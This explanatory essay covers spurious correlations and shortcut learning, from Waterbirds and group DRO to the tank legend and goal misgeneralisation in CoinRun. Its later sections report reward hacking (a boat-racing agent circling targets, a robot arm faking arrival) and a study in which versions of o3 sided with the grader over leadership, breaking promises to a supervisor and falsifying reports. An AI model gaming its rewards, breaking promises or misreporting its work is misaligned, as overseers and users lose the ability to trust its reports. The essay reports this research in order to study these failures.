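A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned other features too, although gradient starvation suggests it would have learned little else. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept most of a trained network fixed and trained only a new last layer, using pictures in which the cue no longer went with the label. The new layer recognised the birds well, which it couldn't have done if the rest of the network had ignored them. In some cases this worked even when the cue had matched the label in every original training picture.

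*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary networks with ones trained by a method that focuses on the group where the network performs worst. Once both had new last layers, they performed about equally well. Most of the method's advantage had come from how the last layer weighted the features.

These results can be reconciled with those from the images of cars under zeros. Shah and colleagues tested whether the vehicle affected the network's answers, and a network could represent the vehicle internally without using it to answer. In the two-cue example, too, the easy cue slows learning of the intended feature but never stops it completely.

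But a network won't always have learned the intended feature well. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues from theory that ordinary training learns this feature well only if it is much less noisy than the shortcut. If the animals are often blurred and the backgrounds always sharp, a new last layer may have little information about the animals to use. *Complexity Matters* (2024) followed the two features through training and found that they occupied largely separate parts of the network. If the shortcut was weakly linked to the label, its part shrank as the network learned the intended feature, but if the link was strong, that part remained however long training went on.

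### Changing which cue wins

More data can help under certain conditions. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The description consists of a rule and a list of corrections for the pictures the rule gets wrong. A complicated rule shortens the whole description only if it makes enough corrections unnecessary.

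Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the background rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per picture on average. After around 3,100 pictures, these corrections add up to the 900 extra bits the shape rule needs, and the shape rule becomes the shorter description. If the background rule were always right, it would need no corrections and would remain the shorter description however many pictures there were.

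The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated but unreliable cue. Kasetty and colleagues report that, on a partly artificial benchmark, real networks switched features as the theory predicted.

Changing the training pictures, as Xiao and colleagues did by giving them random backgrounds, is more direct than adding more pictures. Training on all of ImageNet also helped in their tests, but it doesn't remove the preference for an easy cue. Hermann and colleagues found that the background's availability still affected networks pretrained on ImageNet.

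The training algorithm matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) planted a pixel that revealed the label in pictures of handwritten digits and varied its brightness. It compared stochastic gradient descent, the standard method described above, with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns different features at a more even pace. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned the digits at the same time as the pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digits, which were then the dominant cue.

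## Waterbirds: measuring and removing a known shortcut

When researchers know which cue a network relies on, they can label that cue in every picture and try to stop the network from using it. A standard test of such methods is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forests).

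In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. That gives four groups of very different sizes:

| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A network that recognised only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%, but would get every waterbird on land wrong. A network that got only the 56 waterbirds on land wrong would score 98.8%. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group, which is 0% for both networks.

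Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, so that the rare groups had enough pictures to measure. They did the same in the validation set, which engineers use to choose settings such as the length of training. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set. An ordinary network averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

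### Minimising the largest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the pictures, and the waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group has the largest one:

min over *θ* of max over *g* of (1/*n*₍g₎) Σ loss(*θ*; *x*, *y*)

Here *θ* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and the sum runs over the *n*₍g₎ training pictures *x* in group *g*, with their labels *y*.

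Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on each of the two large groups, 0.6 on landbirds on water and 2.0 on waterbirds on land. Another has a loss of 0.3 on every group. Ordinary training favors the first network because its average loss is about 0.09 instead of 0.3. Group DRO favors the second because its largest group loss is 0.3 instead of 2.0.

To train such a network, the program gives each group a starting weight of 0.25. In each round it picks a random group, picks a random picture from that group and calculates the network's loss on it. It multiplies the group's weight by *e* to the power of (step size × loss), then rescales the four weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that picture, in proportion to the group's weight.

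With a step size of 0.1, a waterbird on land with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight from 0.25 to about 0.29 and lowers the other three to about 0.24 each. After ten pictures from each group, with losses staying at 2 for this group and 0.1 for the others, this group would hold 69% of the total weight. These figures assume one picture per round, but real programs use several. Sagawa and colleagues found that training with these weight updates took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

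### Why it needed strong regularisation

A large network can memorise all 4,795 training pictures. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. The researchers therefore used strong regularisation, which means limiting how closely a network can fit its training pictures. They tried a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual strength and, separately, stopping after one pass through the pictures. The table gives accuracy on test pictures:

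| | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone made the shortcut problem worse. Under the strong penalty, the ordinary network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and it classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly, even in training. Group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly in training, and much of that accuracy carried over to new pictures.

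Under the usual settings, group DRO scored 17 points higher than ordinary training on the worst group in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues write that it did no better under those settings, which matches the result on CelebA, the celebrity photographs, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group.

Small groups are also easier to memorise, so the researchers tried adding *C*/√*n*₍g₎ to each group's loss. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.03 for one of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

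After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training. If future pictures had the same mix of groups as the training set, group DRO would make more than twice as many mistakes overall than ordinary training. Group DRO is worth using only if the mix may change, or if mistakes on the rare groups matter more than mistakes on the common ones.

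### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to make the groups count equally from the start. Reweighting divides each picture's loss by its group's share of the training set, so a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Subsampling discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 56 in each group, or 224 in all, less than 5% of the training set.

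Reweighting has the same weakness as group DRO. Once a network has memorised a picture, its loss on that picture is close to zero, and remains so even when multiplied by 62. Subsampling discards 95% of the pictures, but it avoids this problem by breaking the link between the background and the label. This is probably why it helped the large models in the 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared these methods more evenly than most. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% for subsampling, 87.6% for reweighting and 87.1% for group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs. Across the study's four datasets, subsampling took about 5 minutes per pass through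 the data and group DRO took 39.

Ordinary training scored 85.5%, far above the 63.7% in the earlier study. For ordinary training too, the researchers had chosen the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Much of group DRO's original advantage seems to disappear when ordinary training gets an equally thorough search for good settings.

Balancing isn't always as good as group DRO, which beat the next-best method by 8.4 points on a collection of sentence pairs. The cue, a word such as "never", appears in only a small part of that data, so Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much useful information to remove a fairly minor problem.

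### A new last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson retrained only the last layer to show that networks had learned to recognise the birds, and this retraining is also a remedy. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, their ordinary network got 73.8% of the worst group right on normal Waterbirds pictures and 93.7% after they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so changing how much each part counts might be enough to remove the shortcut.

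They first train a network as usual on all the pictures, then discard its last layer and use the rest to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They take every picture in the smallest group of the validation set and an equal number from each of the other groups, about 500 in all. They fit a logistic regression to this sample to classify the birds from the 2,048 numbers, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. They repeat this ten times with different random samples and average the weights.

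The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was only 87.7%, because there were only 500 pictures for fitting 2,048 weights.

That 92.9% is slightly above group DRO's 91.4%, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The balanced set of about 500 validation pictures included about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set, while group DRO used the validation pictures only to choose settings. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced pictures from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2%. The network had already trained on those pictures, so the numbers it produced for them differed from those for new ones.

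The method also depends on pretraining. All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. A new last layer on an ImageNet network that had not itself been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7%. When the network was trained on Waterbirds without pretraining, the method reached only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 pictures are too few to learn from. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training pictures, the method reached 85.0% without pretraining.

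### Guessing the groups

Labelling the background in every training picture takes a lot of work, so several methods estimate which pictures are exceptions. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary network for a limited time and collects the training pictures that network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the training set with those pictures repeated many times.

If the first network used only the background, its mistakes would be exactly the 240 birds on the wrong background. Twenty copies of each would make 4,800 pictures, slightly more than the 4,555 typical ones. A network trained for too long memorises the exceptions and gets them right, while one stopped too soon also gets many typical pictures wrong. Researchers usually choose when to stop and how many copies to make by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

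This table shows where several methods use group labels, with the Waterbirds results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected:

| Method | Group labels in training set | Group labels in validation set | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 74.9% |
| JTT | No | To choose settings | 86.7% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | No | To choose settings | 88.5% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | No | To guess the training groups and choose settings | 89.0% |
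| Subsampling | Yes | To choose settings | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4% |
| New last layer | No | To train the layer and choose settings | 92.9% |

Correct-n-Contrast finds the exceptions much as JTT does, then trains the network so that its representations of pictures depend less on the cue. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the labelled validation pictures to predict the missing labels in the training set.

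Idrissi and colleagues measured how much the validation labels matter. They chose the settings again, this time by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. These are worst-group accuracies averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text collections, calculated from the drops they report:

| Method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
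| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT did worse than ordinary training when its settings were chosen without group labels, so it is misleading to say that such a method works without them. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has validation pictures with group labels should also train on them, which seems sensible.

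(Both papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list the group sizes. Readers who rely on those lists will think that the smallest group is landbirds on water.)

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use Waterbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still sorts methods by whether they use group labels in training, validation or both. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them in much the same way, and lists GEORGE and ExMap as methods that use no group labels in either stage.

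Ranking the methods reliably from these papers is hard. *SAGE* (2026) takes the scores of competing methods from their original papers, where researchers searched for settings in different ways. Group DRO's worst-group score on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the original study, 87.1% in Idrissi and colleagues' study and 82.2% in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). That spread is larger than many of the claimed improvements.

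The differences between methods are clearest when the training set contains no birds on the wrong background. Group DRO then has no such exceptions to give extra weight to, and in *Automated Background Swapping* its score fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Learning from Failure, which uses no group labels in training, fell from 79.1% to 61.5% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead pretrains image-text models to ignore backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% with or without exceptions in the training set, so pretraining may work better than reweighting when exceptions are missing.

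Another test changes the mix of species within the smallest groups without changing the groups themselves. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods' worst-group accuracy dropped notably in this test. A network can do well on waterbirds on land overall but poorly on one species among them.

The balanced validation set is perhaps the least realistic part of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues warned that choosing settings would be harder if it were skewed. The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested this with little data and very few exceptions in the validation set, and found that choosing settings became unreliable. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent of the five methods it compared, which included group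 DRO and training a new last layer.

In that method, a program changes each picture just enough to switch the network's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then checks whether the change was relevant. If the program turned a forest into a lake but left the bird alone, the edited picture goes into the training set with its old label. This creates the missing exceptions without group labels, though it takes a teacher's time. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

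### Several cues at once

Waterbirds has one known cue. With three cues, each with two possible values, the two kinds of bird would form 16 groups. If each cue misled in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, all three would mislead in one picture in 8,000. A training set the size of Waterbirds would probably contain no such picture, so researchers would have none to reweight or to put in a balanced set. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes a related objection, that rebalancing often requires researchers to know exactly how the data will change.

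Removing one cue can also make a network worse on some pictures, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simple linear model in which each feature adds points when it agrees with the label and subtracts them when it doesn't. Suppose the bird is worth 2 points, the background 3, and a photographer's tag 1.5. The bird itself always points to the right answer, and the network is right if the total is above zero:

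| Background | Tag | Both cues in use | Tag removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Removing the tag makes the network misclassify pictures in the third row, where a helpful tag had been offsetting a misleading background. Researchers who measured only the effect of backgrounds would conclude that the network now relied on them more, although the background still contributes 3 points. The lowest total still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy over all the combinations. Removing only the background makes the network classify every row correctly, because the bird outweighs the tag.

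Neural networks don't necessarily behave like this model. The knee networks learned new patterns when researchers removed the known ones. But Alavi also trained networks on pictures with several planted cues, and those networks showed the predicted gains and losses.

Alavi's method, Peel, edits pictures to change one suspected cue at a time, measures how much the network's score changes, and retrains the network on the edited pictures. On Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts, a version of Peel with a library of exact edits for the known cues beat methods that use group labels. With program-generated edits, Peel improved on ordinary training in five of six tests but did less well than with exact edits. Generated edits may also change the bird along with the background. In a simulation of the linear model with otherwise noiseless data, one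 such mistake among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

### Cues without labels

Whether the background or the bird is the shortcut depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and trained a network to name the background, which made the bird the misleading cue. The network's worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, so it relied on the bird much as a network trained to name the bird relies on the background.

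The search program from Müller and colleagues ranked the Waterbirds background second or third, depending on the measure, but a person still had to judge whether it was a shortcut.

The labels don't have to be perfect, though. In a test on CelebA, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for lipstick instead of gender, along with labels for four distracting traits such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. A good guess at the shortcut may therefore be enough, if the dataset has labels for something closely related to it.

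### Beyond pasted birds

Results on CelebA are also evidence that these methods work on real photographs. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 47.8% to 88.9%, and training a new last layer raised it from 46.9% to 88.3%. But as with Waterbirds, the researchers knew the cue and had labels for it.

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried their method on ImageNet networks, using Xiao and colleagues' pictures with random backgrounds. With the last layer trained on the original pictures, accuracy on random backgrounds was 86%. Training the layer on random backgrounds improved this accuracy significantly, and mixing in original pictures kept most of the accuracy on the originals. This retraining helped only a little on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, where unusual backgrounds aren't the main difficulty.

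Training a new last layer was less successful with texture. Training it on the repainted ImageNet pictures raised the share of answers that followed shape, on pictures where shape and texture conflict, from 21.4% to 34.0%. That is about a fifth of the gain Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network on the repainted pictures. Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures also fell, from 76.0% to 65.1%.

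## What philosophers and AI safety writers took from the tank story

The people who built Waterbirds decided that the bird mattered and the background didn't. A network could not have learned this from the labels alone, because in most of the training pictures the bird and the background both matched the label. Philosophers and writers on AI safety have used the tank story to argue about this difference between what labels specify and what people intend. Most of their arguments would hold even if the episode never took place, because they concern what a network could learn from such photographs.

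### Another definition of the class

The Dreyfus brothers questioned whether the network had failed to generalise at all. Their 1992 article, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes, compares the problem to intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence. Such questions always have more than one possible answer: 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the steps are 2, 4 and 6. Most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. On this view, the tank network had been using "a different definition of 'type'" from the start, and the new photographs merely revealed it.

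This part of the argument is sound. The weather matched the label in every picture, including the held-out ones, so nobody could have used those pictures to show that the network was wrong.

In the article, the brothers then say that a network must share "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization" with the human brain to generalise as people do, a condition that rules out almost any machine. In his book of the same year, Hubert Dreyfus asks only that it share "our commonsense understanding of the world", which leaves open how a machine might get that understanding.

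The tank story doesn't support either condition very well, because the photographs are enough to explain the failure. If the army had photographed tanks and empty woods in both kinds of weather, the weather would have been useless as a cue. A person who had never heard of tanks might also sort the original pictures by weather.

Later experiments count against the stricter condition. When Burgert and colleagues shuffled small parts of pictures, the networks DeiT and CLIP, which have neither a human brain nor a human upbringing, kept almost as much of their accuracy as people did. However, both had learned from labels or captions that people wrote, which may have given them some of the common sense the book requires. Some shared structure may also help, since, as Branwen notes, the brain inspired convolutional networks and their preference for edges.

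### How many rules fit the same pictures

In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky expressed the same problem in numbers. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. A rule that sorts them into two classes can put each picture in either class, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules.

A strip of three pixels, each black or white, can take 8 forms, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for labelling every form yes or no. If someone labels five of the forms, three remain, and 2³ = 8 rules fit all the labels. For any unlabelled form, four of those rules give yes and four give no. The labels therefore don't help a learner classify new pictures unless it prefers some rules to others. This preference is called inductive bias, and Yudkowsky argues that learning from examples depends almost entirely on it.

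*Machine learning and unintended consequences* explains that he also told the tank story in a book chapter, to illustrate the danger of using example cases to produce the goals of advanced AI. One proposal he criticised came from the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who suggested in 2001 that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

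Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. A rule that counts a microscopic smiley face as a smile fits all eleven examples, and so does a rule that doesn't. The difference would have no effect until the machine could make microscopic smiley faces, and then it might fill the galaxy with them.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, had already responded to a draft of the chapter. He objected that even simple networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He also found it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to make that distinction.

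Yudkowsky answers that telling two pictures apart is trivial, and that the problem is deciding which of them should count as a smile. This resolves the supposed contradiction, since a person can easily distinguish the Mona Lisa from a living woman and still say that both are smiling. Hibbard is right that engineers who think of smiley faces can add them to the negative examples, but they can't add cases that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky also imagines a machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. It would have no basis for deciding whether doctors may switch off a patient's life support.

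The counting argument proves that examples alone don't determine a concept, but it is little help in estimating how often training produces the wrong one. A learner that chose at random among the rules that fit the examples would get about half of new pictures right. Real networks do far better, so training must strongly favour some rules. The experiments with easy cues are better evidence of danger than the number of possible rules, because they show which rules training tends to favour.

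Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, because a sufficiently powerful machine could satisfy it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. The machine would then have learned exactly what its designers tried to teach it, and the fault would lie in the goal they chose.

### Branwen's objections

Branwen thinks people should stop presenting the tank story as fact, even if it is a useful fiction. A legend can't show how common or serious dataset bias is, and researchers who build tools such as LIME need real cases to test them on. The story may also make people complacent by suggesting that neural networks are toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways. The first two points are persuasive, particularly since Dietterich's bubbles illustrate the same lesson with better evidence, but the third is a guess about how listeners react.

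Branwen also argues that dataset bias tends to correct itself, because the mistakes a system makes in regular use become new training examples. If a detector missed tanks on cloudy days, for instance, the army could add photographs of the missed tanks to the collection. This works only when somebody finds out the right answer. If a skin classifier labels a melanoma harmless and no doctor removes it, the photograph may go into the collection with the wrong label.

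The third objection is that a wrongly specified goal is a worse problem. One of Branwen's examples is a boat-racing game in which the program earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. A better learning algorithm would only have hit more targets, and more data would not have helped, because the program was already doing what the reward encouraged.

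The distinction between biased data and a wrong goal is less clear in another of the cases, because the faulty reward was itself learned from examples. A simulated robot arm received its rewards from a second network, which had learned to predict people's judgements. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it only looked as if it had arrived.

A correct reward can also lead to the wrong goal. Branwen lists the Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War as a real case of dataset bias. Their trainers used Soviet tanks, and in battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel. The dogs could reach a tank, but they had learned to look for the wrong kind.

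### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

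When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but in the training levels, going right earned as much reward as going for the coin.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some on its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how many, using 50,000 levels for each trained agent:

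| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing two possible goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the goals | 71.70% |

The trained agent did only 3.63 points better than one that blindly moved right, and its skill at avoiding obstacles could explain the difference. ACE is a method from Aligned AI, the company where Leask and colleagues recreated the tank detector. It uses unlabelled pictures from the new levels to find more than one goal that fits the original rewards. The researchers say in the paper's subtitle that ACE solves the problem, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They didn't train an agent with real rewards for the moved coins, so it is unclear how high a score was possible.

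Langosco and colleagues also tested what their agent was aiming for. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it reached it, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different cue from the part that chooses its moves. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

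This is very similar to a classifier's shortcut. New levels with the coin in the usual place would not have exposed it, just as a held-out test doesn't expose a classifier's reliance on the background. The remedy was similar too. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could cope with coins anywhere after training with the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level. These results support Branwen's view that better data can fix dataset bias, provided the designers know what to vary.

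The main difference is that the agent used its skills to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues argue that this is more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes. In CoinRun, the worst outcome was a missed coin, and "go right" barely counts as a goal. The experiment shows that an agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, but it doesn't show that an agent would make elaborate plans to achieve one.

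### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers, and the scores serve as the model's rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They compare the problem to CoinRun and to the pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals.

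They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and the company's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any AI behaved. If each copy then acted on the grader's preferences as described in its own documents, the model was following the grader rather than the leadership.

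DeGrave and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped the markers on two X-rays. Here, though, the cue is the model's belief about who is scoring it rather than part of the picture. The researchers left the grader's preference out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. This is how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per case:

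| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before training on any documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the first set of documents changed little. The second set made the model mostly honest, against the supposed wishes of the company's leadership. The result was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports.

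Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The two versions differed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership. If later versions had just learned the documents better, their behavior in those conflicts should have changed as well.

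To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one question of style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

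More varied training may not remove this tendency. In CoinRun, designers can put the coin in the middle of a level, and an agent that just runs to the right will miss the reward. But they can't create an example in which satisfying the grader loses reward, because the grader gives the reward. If a model wrongly predicts what the grader will reward, further training can correct the prediction without changing the model's aim of satisfying the grader.

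The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Since these versions had no safety training, the results don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise.

### What makes a cue spurious?

It isn't obvious whether the grader's approval counts as a spurious cue. The table shows how many of the 287 papers in Bell and Wang's review raised each objection to a correlation, with some papers raising more than one. The last two columns apply the objections to the tank story and to a model that sides with its grader:

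| Objection to the correlation | Share of papers | Weather in the tank story | The grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't hold on new data | 44% | Applies | Applies where there is no grader, or a different one |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% | Applies | Applies if the task is to do what the developers want |
| It is harmful | 28% | Applies if an army relies on the detector | Applies if the model deceives people |
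| A person wouldn't use it | 18% | Applies to anyone who knows what a tank is | Doubtful, since students also study for the exam |
| It isn't causal | 4% | Applies | Doesn't apply, because approval produces the reward |

Bell and Wang point out that each of the four common objections depends on a further choice. Relevance depends on the task. ImageNet has no class for the angler holding the tench, so the angler counts as irrelevant there, but might matter to the photographer. No correlation holds under all conditions, and papers rarely specify the relevant conditions. Human perception varies between societies, and developers often want a system to do better than people. As for harm, an image generator that shows nurses mostly as women matches the profession today but also reinforces a stereotype.

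They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the researcher expects as well as on the data. In one maze experiment, for example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards fitted both shape and colour, so this choice was a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape and not the colour.

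Once the designers have made that choice, they can test whether the agent does what they want. Likewise, if developers want a model to keep its promises even when the grader would reward breaking them, they have to say so and test for it, because a high score from the grader can't show that the model will keep them.
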